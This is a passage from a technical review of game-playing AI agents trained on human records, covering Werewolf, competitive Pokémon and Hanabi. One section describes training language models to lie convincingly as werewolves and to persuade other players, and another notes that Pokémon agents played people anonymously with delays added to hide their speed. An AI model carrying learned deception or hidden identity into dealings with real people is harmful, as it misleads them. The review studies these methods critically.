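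Several choices in the self-play stage kept the agents from settling into a single pattern. Wu and colleagues trained four sets of policies in parallel. In each game, the latest version played three seats on average, and versions drawn at random from the last 500 saved played six. The werewolves and villagers had separate networks, and the werewolves' network was updated five times as often because lying convincingly proved much harder to learn.

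The Presenter, a second language model, turns the Thinker's grid into a speech. To check a draft, the system runs the Listener on it and compares the resulting grid with the Thinker's. The draft's claims about the speaker must match the Thinker's grid exactly, and its claims about other players must be consistent with that grid. If the draft fails, the Presenter writes another.

The Listener and Presenter can each be a general model such as GPT-4 or a small 6-billion-parameter model that the team trained on the 260,000 speeches. The small Presenter learned from what people said, but the small Listener learned from grids that GPT-3.5 had filled in, so it may have inherited GPT-3.5's misreadings.

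### How the Thinker performed

In the first test, each model voted as an ordinary villager at about 1,200 points in 300 games kept out of training. The people in the recordings identified werewolves most accurately, followed by the Thinker, which did better than both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Thinker's accuracy rose from one day of the game to the next, while the GPT models' accuracy tended to fall as the conversation grew longer.

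Ten people who knew the game well ranked about 2,000 speeches without knowing which model had written each one. The small model with the Thinker ranked above GPT-4 without it. The models differed most when they played werewolves, since the weaker ones often revealed their role.

Wu and colleagues then ran about 600 full games for each of three mixtures of agents. In games where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions played together, adding the Thinker raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 33.0% to 45.0%, but GPT-4's only from 42.5% to 46.3%. The small model with the Thinker won 45.9% of its games, about the same as GPT-4 with the Thinker.

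Finally, 12 people took part in 200 games, each with one person and eight agents. The people won 40.5% of the time, against 46.9% for GPT-4 with the Thinker and 45.3% for the small model with the Thinker. Part of the gap comes from role assignment. Werewolves won far more often than villagers, and the win rates by role imply that the person was a werewolf in only about 22% of games instead of the expected third. If the person had been a werewolf in a third of games, the people would have won about 43%. One player among nine also has limited influence, so the test is weak evidence of how the agent would do at a table full of people.

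The werewolf agents won about 64% of the games with people, compared with roughly 80% of the agent-only games that included plain GPT-4. Wu and colleagues report that people often became suspicious of werewolves who had fooled other agents, for example because the werewolves all voted for the same player. One would expect this weakness from self-play. But part of the drop may be due to the absence of plain GPT-4, which was an unusually hesitant villager.

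The evaluations cannot show how much of the Thinker's gains came from the recordings, because every version with a Thinker used the same one, trained on both recordings and self-play. Song and colleagues, who criticized the recordings for idle chatter and unserious moves, also object that nobody systematically audited the games. But they were presenting a rival dataset and did not measure how common unserious play is, and the players in the recordings still voted better than any model tested.

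### Experts who wrote down their reasons

Ye and colleagues had their experts play with randomly assigned roles on a purpose-built platform. The players gave a reason for each night action. For each speech, they outlined which role they wanted to appear to have, how they would label each of the other players and whom they would ask people to vote for. With each vote, they wrote notes on the day, a reason and a guess at everybody's role.

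The fine-tuning examples follow the same structure. The prompt gives the player's role, facts such as deaths and past votes, and then the speeches, with a warning that they may contain lies. The model answers by filling in named fields. For a speech, these are the role to present, a label for each player, the intended vote and finally the speech itself. On later days, the notes can replace the earlier speeches, and the model then can't see anything the notes leave out.

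In votes, the reason comes before the choice and can shape it. Ye and colleagues say the same is true of night actions, but in their printed example the Seer names the player to check before explaining why, so the explanation can only justify the choice.

Both groups' agents plan a speech before writing it. Wu and colleagues' software reconstructed the plans in its training data from what people said, while Ye and colleagues' experts wrote theirs down. Ye and colleagues' agent also reads the speeches themselves, which can contain clues that cannot be recorded in a grid of claimed roles. In a game that Ye and colleagues published, a person playing a werewolf claims to be the Seer and begins an argument with "If I were a werewolf impersonating the Seer". The agent in seat 9 points out that a real Seer would have no reason to think that way.

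The annotated games supplied 12,000 of the 25,000 fine-tuning examples. About as many came from general text unrelated to the game, and the rest were 380 explanations of jargon and 372 questions and answers on strategy. The team trained two clones on these examples, starting from Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning clearly improved the models' understanding of the game. On the 51 test games, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy in judging whether players were on the good or the werewolf side rose from 63.9% to 79.3%, compared with 76.1% for the experts. Calling everybody good in a nine-player game would score about 67%, which is better than the original model did. The model's voting improved less. On the villagers' side, it voted for werewolves 71.1% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 66.5%, while the experts did so 76.7% of the time.

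### Learning from single labels

The clone had also learned the experts' mistakes, so Ye and colleagues added a second stage, Multi-agent KTO (MaKTO). KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

Many methods for learning from preferences need two responses to the same situation and a judgment of which is better. Werewolf games rarely provide such pairs, because a player gives only one speech at each point in the game and nobody sees how the others would have reacted to a different one. KTO needs only single responses, each labeled "desirable" or "unacceptable".

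Let x be the situation and y the response, such as a vote or a speech. KTO compares the policy in training, π_θ, with a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which here is the clone:

r = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

If the response has become more likely than it was under the clone, r is positive. If it has become less likely, r is negative. The reference point z₀ is the average KL divergence of the new policy from the clone. The loss for one example is then

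λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the response is desirable

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if the response is unacceptable

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β (unrelated to the β in the Thinker's loss) sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in r. Training lowers the loss by making desirable responses more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so a response whose probability has already changed a lot gets little further push, which limits the effect of any single example.

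Ye and colleagues used 12,000 desirable examples with a weight of λ_D = 0.7 and 8,000 unacceptable ones with a weight of λ_U = 1. The weighted totals are 8,400 and 8,000, so the two groups had similar influence overall.

These examples came from new games, for which the team drew the players at random from a pool of models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several fine-tuned models of different sizes. It mixed the models to stop the agent from learning habits that work only against copies of itself.

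### Labelling one step at a time

Ye and colleagues labelled individual steps in three ways, rather than using the simplest method, which labels everything the winners did as desirable and everything the losers did as unacceptable.

Fixed rules labeled night actions and votes as desirable or unacceptable. For example, it was desirable for the Seer to find a werewolf or for villagers to vote one out, and unacceptable for the Witch to poison a villager or for a villager to abstain. Labels for speeches depended on the vote that followed. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the speaker survived the vote, and an ordinary villager's was desirable if the speaker received no votes. The speech of anyone voted out was unacceptable. Finally, another language model, such as GPT-4o, checked for speeches that contradicted themselves or known facts.

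Suppose the Seer checks player 5 on the second night and finds a werewolf, but the villagers lose the game. The fixed rules label the check desirable, while labels based on the outcome would make it unacceptable. To illustrate the effect of each label, assume that the clone gave this check a probability of 0.2, with β = 1 and z₀ = 0.1.

| New probability of the check | r | Loss with the step label | Loss with the outcome label |
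|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Minimizing the loss makes the check more likely under the step label but less likely under the outcome label, so the outcome label trains the Seer to avoid a choice that worked.

In the published game with people, by contrast, the winners played badly. Agents played all six villagers, and people played the werewolves. On the first day, three of the agents joined the werewolves in voting out the real Seer, but the villagers still won. Outcome labels would have rewarded those three votes, whereas the fixed rules count voting out a fellow villager as unacceptable.

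With the smaller model, training on step labels gave an average win rate of 54.5%, and training on outcome labels gave 45.8%. The clone won 49.6% in the same comparison, so training on outcomes was worse than stopping after imitation.

Step labels use hidden roles that the player could not have known, so they reward lucky guesses along with good reasoning. Much of this luck should average out over thousands of examples, but the effect of a bad rule does not. For example, the rules always reward the Witch for saving the first night's victim. In test games against GPT-4o, the 72-billion-parameter clone did so 58% of the time before KTO and every time after it. Ye and colleagues defend this as the safest choice, because the Witch cannot tell whether the werewolves have attacked one of their own. In the published game, the victim was a werewolf. The Witch saved him, he posed as the Seer, and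 the Witch voted with him against the real one. A person who knows that the agent always saves the first night's victim can plan around it.

Ye and colleagues also report that KTO improved the Seer's checks, the Witch's use of poison and the accuracy of votes. The rules reward most of these directly, so the improvements show that the training worked as intended. Win rates are a better test of whether the rules describe good play.

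### Results against models and people

In the main tournament, one model controlled all six villagers and another controlled all three werewolves. Each pair of models played 100 games and swapped sides halfway. MaKTO, the 72-billion-parameter model after KTO, won 61% of its games on average. That average includes an assumed 50% win rate against itself, and is about 63% without it.

| Opponent | Clone's win rate | MaKTO's win rate |
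|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 62% |
| "Mix" agent | 55% | 53% |
| Smaller clone | 43% | 51% |

Across these five opponents, KTO raised the average from 58% to about 64%. The standard error of that difference is roughly 3 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Some of the gain may come from having trained with some of these opponents, since GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the smaller clone were all in the training pool.

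The Mix agent follows Wu and colleagues' design, in which a component trained by reinforcement learning makes the decisions and a language model speaks. MaKTO won 53 of 100 games against Mix, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches. The 95% interval for MaKTO's win rate runs from about 43% to 63%, so either agent could be better. Mix is also a new version of the design, so the match is weak evidence about FanLang-9 itself.

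The tests against people were much smaller. MaKTO played 20 games against teams drawn from 14 players who had each played more than 1,000 games. It won 12, five of ten as the villagers and seven of ten as the werewolves. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is on a par with skilled players, but the 95% interval for its true win rate is about 39% to 78%, so it could also be clearly weaker or far stronger than them.

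A second test mixed people and several kinds of agent at the same table for 30 games. MaKTO won 61.8% of the time (± 8.3 points), and people averaged 54%. MaKTO's figures match 21 wins in 34 appearances, with 8.3 points as one standard error, so chance could easily produce the difference from the human average. Still, this test is closer to ordinary play than the team matches, in which agents on the same team shared the same habits.

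People also guessed whether each of the other players was human or an AI. They were right about MaKTO 48.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the clone, 76.1% for Mix and 76.6% for GPT-4o. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and MaKTO was already present after imitation, but GPT-4o and MaKTO are built on different models, so the annotated games may not explain all of it. Ye and colleagues treat a score below 50% as passing a kind of Turing test. Whether that is justified depends on how often people mistook other people for AIs. If they rarely did, being called an AI about half the time would still distinguish MaKTO from human players.

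MaKTO kept only part of its advantage when a Hunter replaced the Guard, who was in every game used for KTO. It averaged 56.3% in the Hunter version, compared with 50.7% for the clone and 56.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o won 54% of its direct games against MaKTO, up from 35% in the Guard version. The Hunter was new only in the KTO stage, since 134 of the 331 annotated games included one, although Ye and colleagues present the role as new to MaKTO.

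### Why the expert games needed new play

The experiments on the smaller model show what the second stage added. Ye and colleagues applied KTO to the same clone, using labelled play from three sources. The win rates against individual opponents explain the averages.

| Version of the smaller model | Against GPT-4o | Against Mix | Against the clone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 56% | 42% | 50% | 49.9% |
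| KTO, games with the mixed pool | 63% | 45% | 52% | 53.4% |
| KTO, self-play games | 44% | 29% | 62% | 48.3% |
| KTO, annotated games only | 36% | 31% | 34% | 37.4% |

The averages also include matches among the three KTO versions. Self-play averages 5.1 percentage points below the full method, and annotated games alone average 16.0 points below it. The paper's text instead gives the mixed pool a 4% advantage over self-play and puts the loss from using only annotated games at 13%. Those two figures are actually differences from the clone, which Ye and colleagues printed next to each average in the paper's first version, from January 2025, as +0.04 for the mixed pool and −0.13 for annotated games.

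The self-play model was the best at beating the clone it started from, but self-play made it worse against GPT-4o and Mix. Testing it only against related models would have shown clear progress and missed this decline. The self-play and mixed-pool versions each won half the games they played against each other.

The poor result for the annotated games is harder to explain. One reason may be that the clone had already trained on the same games. It may also have had too few examples, since the 331 games contain about 10,300 speeches, actions and votes, roughly half the number of examples the other two versions had. Or the labels may have covered the wrong mistakes. The clone makes errors that experts don't, such as inventing events, and these appear only in games it plays itself. The kart program described in the background section had the same problem until people corrected its own driving.

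Like relabelling, selecting from the expert records did not improve on imitating all of them. Ye and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter clone on only the desirable steps from the annotated games. It averaged 48.3%, against 50.0% for the clone trained on good and bad steps together and 59.3% for MaKTO. They suggest that discarding the bad steps left too little data.

The human games still gave the model its jargon, its style of speech and much of its ability to judge the other players, and all three KTO versions started from the clone. The labels for the new games also depended on human knowledge, because people wrote the rules for good play. But the human records could not provide practice from the positions that the model itself reached. Nobody ran the same KTO training without the cloning stage, so how much cloning contributed to the final win rate is unknown. Other agents rely on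 interaction from the start. For example, Taylor, Yang and colleagues, in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a single model by having it play every part in the conversation.

### Human games as an answer key

Song and colleagues used human games to score agents instead of training them. Their benchmark, WereBench, draws on more than 80 televised games with 48 players and 15 variants of the rules. Two annotators working independently on a tenth of the material agreed closely about who was speaking and what had happened in the game. (One published statistic must be wrong, however. The dataset supposedly contains 32.4 million tokens of speech, which over 100 hours would be about 90 per second.)

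Each question puts a model in the position of the winning side's best player at a decisive moment and offers nine possible actions. The correct answer paraphrases what that player did. In one example, player 7 is a werewolf who has claimed to be the Guard. In a public speech, player 7 names the last two villagers with special roles. The speech sounds like an argument to the other players, but it tells the werewolf's partners whom to kill. A count of wins would not show whether a model can recognise such a move.

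Language models from 2025 varied widely in their scores on these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 72.0% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 61.4% and GPT-5 60.3%. Eight of the 15 models scored below 50%. GPT-5-nano scored lowest at 31.7%, which is above the 11% expected from guessing among nine options, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random. Most models were better at choosing a persuasive statement than at reasoning about lies or weighing alternative actions.

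Gemini's lead may be inflated, because Song and colleagues used the same model to write the questions and the wrong answers. People checked its output, but a model may still be better at rejecting wrong answers written in its own style. Gemini did not lead on either of the two other tests, which did not depend on written options. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the best player's vote most often, at 78.2%, and GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents, at 61.6%.

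The answer key is also biased, because Song and colleagues took the correct answers only from the winning side, even though they wanted to avoid judging players by the final result. A winning player's move was not necessarily the best of the nine options, and a model that picks an equally good alternative gets no credit. Testing other expert players on the same questions would show how often skilled people disagree with the key, but the main results include only language models.

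### Training models to deceive

A good werewolf has to lie, and both training methods reward lying well. Ye and colleagues label a werewolf's speech desirable when the speaker is not voted out, and their experts wrote notes explaining the purpose of each deception. The training also affected how opponents played. When GPT-4o played the villagers, its Witch poisoned a fellow villager in 32% of games against the clone and in 48% against MaKTO.

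Ye and colleagues warn that language models could learn sophisticated deception from such training, although they regard bluffing in a game, where everyone has agreed to it, as fundamentally different from deceiving people elsewhere. They say that these abilities should stay within games and that they will release the model only for research, not for commercial use. Restricting its use does not change what the model has learned. All their experiments take place inside Werewolf, so they provide no evidence on whether deception learned in the game carries over to other conversations.

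Later work has made influencing other players an explicit goal. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier agents for social deduction games focused on processing information and choosing strategies but neglected persuasion. They model each speaker as a leader who chooses words based on how the next player is likely to respond.

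## Pokémon: learning from public battle replays

Competitive Pokémon players have been saving their own battles for more than a decade, and millions of these records are public, whereas Werewolf researchers had to record or commission the games they trained on. Each Pokémon record shows the battle as a spectator saw it, but an agent has to play with one player's knowledge. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced Metamon, a system that reconstructs what each player knew and trains agents on the result.

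### A two-player game with hidden teams

The battles take place on Pokémon Showdown, a website with thousands of daily players. Before a battle, each player builds a team of six Pokémon and picks four moves for each one. Most versions of the game also let players choose an ability and a held item for each Pokémon. Each side has one Pokémon on the field at a time. Every turn, both players secretly choose either to use one of their active Pokémon's four moves or to switch to one of their other five Pokémon, so each player has at most nine options. Many moves have random effects. A player loses when all six of their Pokémon have fainted.

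A Pokémon battle is a two-player zero-sum game, so an agent doesn't need allies or shared conventions. The difficulty comes from chance and hidden information. In the first four generations of the game, which Metamon started with, players see an opposing Pokémon only when it enters the field and learn its moves only as it uses them. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first generation allows up to about 10⁵⁷ teams, or about 3 × 10²³ counting only the choices that reasonably skilled players make at least 1% of the time. Experienced players narrow this down further during a battle because they know which Pokémon and moves usually go together, and replays contain a great deal of evidence about these habits.

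### Rebuilding one player's view

Grigsby and colleagues illustrate the reconstruction with a battle from 2018. The first player opens with Piloswine and the second with Electrode. Electrode makes it rain. Piloswine then knocks out Electrode with Earthquake and loses 9% of its health to its Life Orb, an item that strengthens attacks but hurts the holder. A spectator now knows Piloswine's item and one of its moves, while its player already knew all four moves and the rest of the team.

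Metamon recovers that player's view in four steps:

1. Simulate. Software replays the log turn by turn from the spectator's position and collects everything it reveals about both teams. By the end of this battle, Earthquake is still the only known move for Piloswine, and the log has revealed nothing about the same player's Jynx except that it was on the team.
2. Infer. The software fills the gaps with likely choices, based on Showdown's statistics about the teams people use. It gives Piloswine the moves Avalanche, Stealth Rock and Stone Edge, and gives Jynx an item, an ability and four moves.
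3. Backfill. The software copies the completed team back to the first turn. The record now shows the player choosing Earthquake from four known moves, with five known team members in reserve. The opponent's side stays as it looked at the time, so Electrode still has an unknown item and ability.
4. Convert. The software rewrites each turn in the format that an agent receives in live play, which consists of 87 words and 48 numbers, and adds the chosen action and a reward. The words describe only the opposing Pokémon on the field, so the agent has to remember the ones it saw earlier.

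Each battle yields two trajectories, one from each player's side. A trajectory is the sequence of what that player saw, did and received as reward. This turned 475,000 battles played between 2014 and September 2024 into about 950,000 trajectories, with 38 million steps in total, or about 40 per trajectory.

### Wrong guesses and missing actions

Guessing a player's team incorrectly can turn a sensible decision into a bad training example. Suppose the reconstruction gives Piloswine the move Avalanche, which it didn't actually know, and Avalanche would have been the best move on a later turn. The record then shows an experienced player choosing not to use it, and a model trained to imitate these players learns to do the same. Better guesses reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because the log doesn't list every move a Pokémon knew. Later versions of the dataset published by Metamon base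 their guesses on what other replays revealed.

When a sleeping or paralysed Pokémon fails to act, the log does not show which move its player had chosen. Grigsby and colleagues filled these gaps with a small clone's predictions, then replaced those with a more accurate clone's. A 15-million-parameter clone retrained on the new labels did better than a 200-million-parameter clone trained on the old ones. The smaller network and its training method had not changed, so the result supports the data-centric approach.

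Unreliable records also caused a weakness in play. Each move can be used only a limited number of times per battle, but these uses are hard to count accurately from replays. The developers left the counts out of the agent's input, assuming it would rarely survive long enough to need them. Their best agents did, and the most noticeable flaw in those agents became losing battles by running out of moves.

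### Weighted behaviour cloning

The replays come from players of every level, so plain cloning would copy many mistakes. Metamon keeps the cloning loss but multiplies each recorded action by a weight. For a battle with T steps, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ w(hₜ, aₜ) log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the network's summary of the battle up to step t, aₜ is the action the person took and w is the weight.

The weights come from a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. The result of the battle counts for 100 points, and damage, healing and similar events count for about a point or less each. The critic learns by making its successive estimates consistent: its value for an action should match the reward that came next plus its value for the following decision. Written Q(h, a), this estimate gives the action's advantage:

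A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose

A positive advantage means that the critic scores the recorded action above the policy's usual play. The comparison below shows how Metamon's three main weighting rules treat two recorded moves, one with an advantage of +0.1 and the other with −0.2.

| Rule | Weight at +0.1 | Weight at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation: w = 1 | 1 | 1 |
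| Binary filter: w = 1 if A > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential: w = exp(0.5 × A) | 1.05 | 0.90 |

If the policy gives each move a probability of 0.3, each contributes −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 to the imitation loss, before averaging. Under the binary filter, the second move contributes nothing, so the network doesn't learn to copy it. Under the exponential rule, the moves contribute 1.27 and 1.09, which is close to imitation. The weights differ much more when the advantages are larger. An advantage of +10 would give a weight of 148, which Metamon caps at 50, and an advantage of −20 would give about 0.00005.

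Because the critic rates each action separately, the policy can learn good moves and ignore bad ones regardless of who won the battle. It can also combine good decisions from different players, which is how offline reinforcement learning can produce an agent better than the players in its records. Selecting good steps did not help Ye and colleagues' Werewolf clone, but they had far fewer human examples to choose from.

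The critic can also be wrong, especially about actions that people rarely took. The weighted loss limits the damage because it trains the policy only on actions in the records. Grigsby and colleagues also tried a riskier version that pushes the policy directly towards actions the critic rates highly. In tests against a small clone, all the versions with a critic beat plain imitation at every network size, but they differed little from one another. Better labels for the missing actions did not noticeably help these versions, probably because the critic already let them ignore many of the bad guesses.

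### From average to advanced play

Showdown's public ladder matches players with similar ratings, so a raw win rate is a poor measure of skill. GXE is more useful. PokéAgent Challenge's *An Intro to Pokémon AI for Researchers* describes it as a player's approximate chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The best players score between 74% and 90%, depending on the generation.

The largest agent trained only on human replays, with 200 million parameters, had a GXE of 41% to 58% across the four generations. It was roughly an average player, although people who play these old versions tend to be experienced. After Grigsby and colleagues added games between agents to the training data, their best agent, SyntheticRL-V2, reached 64% to 80%. They estimate that this put it in the top 10% of active usernames in each generation, though many players have several usernames. The 80% is its first-generation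 score from before a tournament that required strong players to open new, low-rated accounts, and it had fallen to 77% by the end of its run.

By then, about four million of Metamon's five million training trajectories came from games between agents. Some of the "human" trajectories also recorded agents' play, because the newest replays included Metamon's own ladder battles. The agents played anonymously, and the developers added random delays to hide their speed. Their battles can affect Showdown's usage statistics, which the community uses to evaluate rule changes and Metamon uses to infer hidden teams.

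### Why unusual teams helped

Most of the added games used deliberately unusual teams. Software generated about 1,000 of these teams for each ruleset, and the developers had many different agents play one another with them.

The self-play games use odd teams because the network predicts the opponent's actions from everything it has seen in the battle. Suppose, using invented percentages, that after a common opening people switch Pokémon 60% of the time and the agent's own copies do so 20% of the time. If the training data contains two self-play games with this opening for every human one, the network will predict a switch about (0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 3 = 33% of the time, far below the human rate. If the self-play games instead start with Pokémon that people almost never lead with, the network can distinguish them from human games. It then still predicts a switch 60% of the time after the common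 opening, while learning from self-play about damage, random effects and situations that the replays cover poorly.

Grigsby and colleagues tested the alternative by adding two million self-play trajectories with realistic teams to the training data of an earlier agent, SyntheticRL-V1. After further training, the new version beat SyntheticRL-V1 in 59% to 64% of games, depending on the generation. A control trained for just as long on the old data won 48% to 54%. However, the new version's gains against people were inconsistent. The developers watched its battles and concluded that it played as if its opponent were SyntheticRL-V1.

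They then went back to SyntheticRL-V1 and instead added two million trajectories with unusual teams, which the final agent also trained on. But this data also had more varied opponents, including agents that imitated human play, so the experiment does not show how much the teams themselves mattered. A mixed pool of opponents also worked better than self-play in Werewolf.

Self-play without human replays has produced strong players in a simpler format, where the site gives both players random teams. Grigsby and colleagues describe two earlier agents trained this way. One had a GXE of 72% in the seventh generation, and the other, which also used search, had 79.5% in the fourth. These scores are not directly comparable with Metamon's, since formats with random teams attract more casual players and do not require an agent to anticipate the teams people design. Nobody has reported training the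 same Metamon agent without human replays, so it is unknown how much the replays contribute to its final strength.

### Language models without replay training

General language models are trained on plenty of text about Pokémon, so a developer can ask one to choose moves without training it on battles. *PokeLLMon* (2024) does this and gives the model added information about the game. It reports winning 48.6% of 105 ladder battles with random teams, and 56% of 50 games against an invited player with 15 years of experience. Its subtitle describes the system as a "human-parity agent", but Grigsby and colleagues point out that the ladder's matchmaking pushes nearly everyone's win rate towards 50% unless they are far below human level.

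They tested the same system in the first four generations, using GPT-4o and prompts rewritten for those rules. In 75 battles, it was not competitive with Metamon. The system's trouble with long-term planning, which its developers had noticed, was more obvious in these longer games. Metamon also played the search program Foul Play in 300 battles per generation, beating it in the first two generations and drawing with it in the third and fourth.

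Adding search helps language models play better. *PokéChamp* (2025) has a model propose moves, predict the opponent's replies and evaluate the resulting positions. It won 76% of its games against the strongest earlier language-model agent. Even with a small 8-billion-parameter model, it won 64% against that agent running on GPT-4o. Its projected ladder rating would place it between the top 30% and the top 10% of players. *Porimon* (2026) instead gives its agent extra game knowledge and uses a damage calculator built by the player community. *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025) found that models had to reason step by step to play competently. That reasoning takes time, and Showdown normally allows only 60 to 90 seconds per turn.

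### The PokéAgent Challenge

The developers of Metamon and PokéChamp brought these approaches together in a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. More than 100 teams took part. The organisers released over 4 million trajectories rebuilt from human battles, 18 million from games between agents and more than 200,000 Pokémon teams. They ran the battles on a separate server to avoid interfering with human players.

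The first-generation winner, PA-Agent, started from Metamon's method and the human replays. Over six rounds of training, its developers cut the share of human data from 100% to 10%, replacing it with games between their own models, to reduce the number of poor human decisions in the training data. PA-Agent won its final 50–28. In the ninth generation, Foul Play won 50–14 without learning a policy from replays. It searches ten or more turns ahead on promising lines, but depends on human data from usage statistics, forum posts and public replays to guess the opponent's hidden choices.

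Metamon also influenced teams other than PA-Agent. Teams that had built on its public agents took 13 of the 16 places in the two final brackets. One of the organisers' Metamon agents, which could not win prizes, finished ahead of every participant in the first-generation qualifier.

No language-model agent came close to the top in battles. Karten and colleagues describe weaker models "panicking" after a small mistake and making more until they lost winnable games. Time limits also hurt performance, since some models ran out of time or fell back on simpler methods. The organisers later added a ladder with almost unlimited thinking time. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the language models on that ladder, at about 7 cents per game, and GPT-5.2 ranked second, at about $1.25.

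The competition's other track was a race to the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*, a single-player adventure. The winner, Heatz, had a language model write small programs for each part of the route, trained neural networks to imitate those programs, then improved the networks with reinforcement learning. Because the programs supplied the demonstrations, people did not have to record any play. Heatz finished in 40 minutes, compared with 82 minutes for an average person and 18 for a top human speedrunner. The fastest entry that relied on a language model throughout took 89 minutes, and models without supporting software made almost no progress.

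Newer language models still trail the best human players at speedrunning. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many game frames a model needed to win the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. The fastest model, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames, about four times the human record of 40,435.

### Stronger agents after the challenge

Metamon's developers have continued to add games between agents. In their documentation, UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, they credit these games with almost all of the improvement and suggest using human replays mainly for early training. The human dataset has also grown, to 5.3 million trajectories. For Kakuna, one of the newer agents, they reduced the weight of human replays in favour of high-rated self-play.

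| Agent | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRL-V2 (original paper) | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% | – |
| Kakuna (December 2025) | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% |
| TaurosV0 (May 2026) | 83% | – | – | – | – |

These are GXE scores against people. In the first generation, a combination of agents called TaurosEnsemble has held first place on the human ladder. Progress is less clear in the third and fourth generations. In a tournament among Metamon agents using the same set of teams, Kakuna scored 63% in the third generation and 60% in the fourth, while SyntheticRL-V2, an older agent, scored 55% in both. Against people, Kakuna scored slightly lower than SyntheticRL-V2. The ratings against people date from different periods and are somewhat noisy, so Kakuna may not be worse. But like the experiment with realistic teams, this comparison suggests that progress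 against other agents can overstate progress against people.

### Doubles battles

In the official doubles format, each player brings four of their six Pokémon to the battle and has two on the field at a time. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) first trained an agent to imitate play in public replays of this format, then trained it further through self-play with search, using hundreds of human-designed teams. The agent won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches on the public ladder. Most of that strength comes from search during the battle. Without search, the trained policy lost even to a simple program that looks a short way ahead, whereas Metamon plays well without search. Yu's test was also easier than Metamon's in one respect, since both players could see nearly everything about each other's teams except each Pokémon's stat allocation.

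Team variety remains a problem in doubles. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that could beat a professional player when both sides always used the same single team. As the number of training teams grew, the method that had worked best with one team played worse and became easier to exploit, although it coped better with unseen teams. According to Yu, strong players can also adapt to the *VGC-Bench* agent and beat it after a few games.

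## Hanabi: cooperating with people from few recorded games

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who all win or lose together. An agent needs to share its partners' conventions to be of much use to them, whereas a Pokémon agent can beat people without sharing any of theirs. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

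On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies every matching card in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers one token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any stack. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

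Hanabi is nearly solved for agents playing with copies of themselves. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that averages 24.61 points in self-play. Scores fall sharply when the partner changes. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), agents trained with IPPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 24.53 with copies of themselves, 15.63 with agents from other runs of the same training, and 3.96 with Will-Hanabi, a program that hobbyists wrote to follow human players' conventions.

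### One hint, two meanings

Suppose that at the start of a game, a player's partner hints that the leftmost and rightmost of the player's five cards are red. The player sees no other red cards. Taken literally, the hint means each of the two cards has a 3 in 10 chance of being a red 1, so playing either one would fail 70% of the time.

Many players on the website hanab.live follow the H-Group conventions, a written system that they teach one another. They call a player's rightmost unhinted card the "chop", and it is the next card to discard. If a hint points to several unhinted cards, including the chop, it refers to the chop and means either "play this" or "don't discard this". H-Group players protect 2s and 5s with number hints, and no other card needs protection this early, so the red hint means "play the rightmost card".

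Another pair of players might have agreed that a colour hint means "play the leftmost card it points to". If the rightmost card is a red 1 and the leftmost a red 4, a player following the H-Group rule plays the 1 and scores a point, while a player following the other rule plays the 4 and loses a life. Agents trained by self-play can settle on either rule.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far people go beyond the literal meaning of hints. For every card played in 425 hanab.live games, they computed the exact chance of failure for someone who took the hints literally. That chance averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. They call this difference of about 26 percentage points the convention gap. In simulated games between simple rule-based agents, the gap was −0.6 points. A positive gap doesn't prove that players share a set of rules,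 because it also appears when a partner just tends to hint at playable cards.

People also look for intentions in an AI's hints. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,035 older games in which people played with one of three AI partners. One of them, Full, chose hints to get the person to take a particular action, while another, Outer, gave informative hints without planning the person's response. People took similar risks with both. Based only on what the hints literally said, the cards they played had about a 39% chance of failing with Full and 41% with Outer. The plays actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 34.4% with Outer, probably because many people read instructions into Outer's hints that weren't there.

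### The dispute over Overcooked

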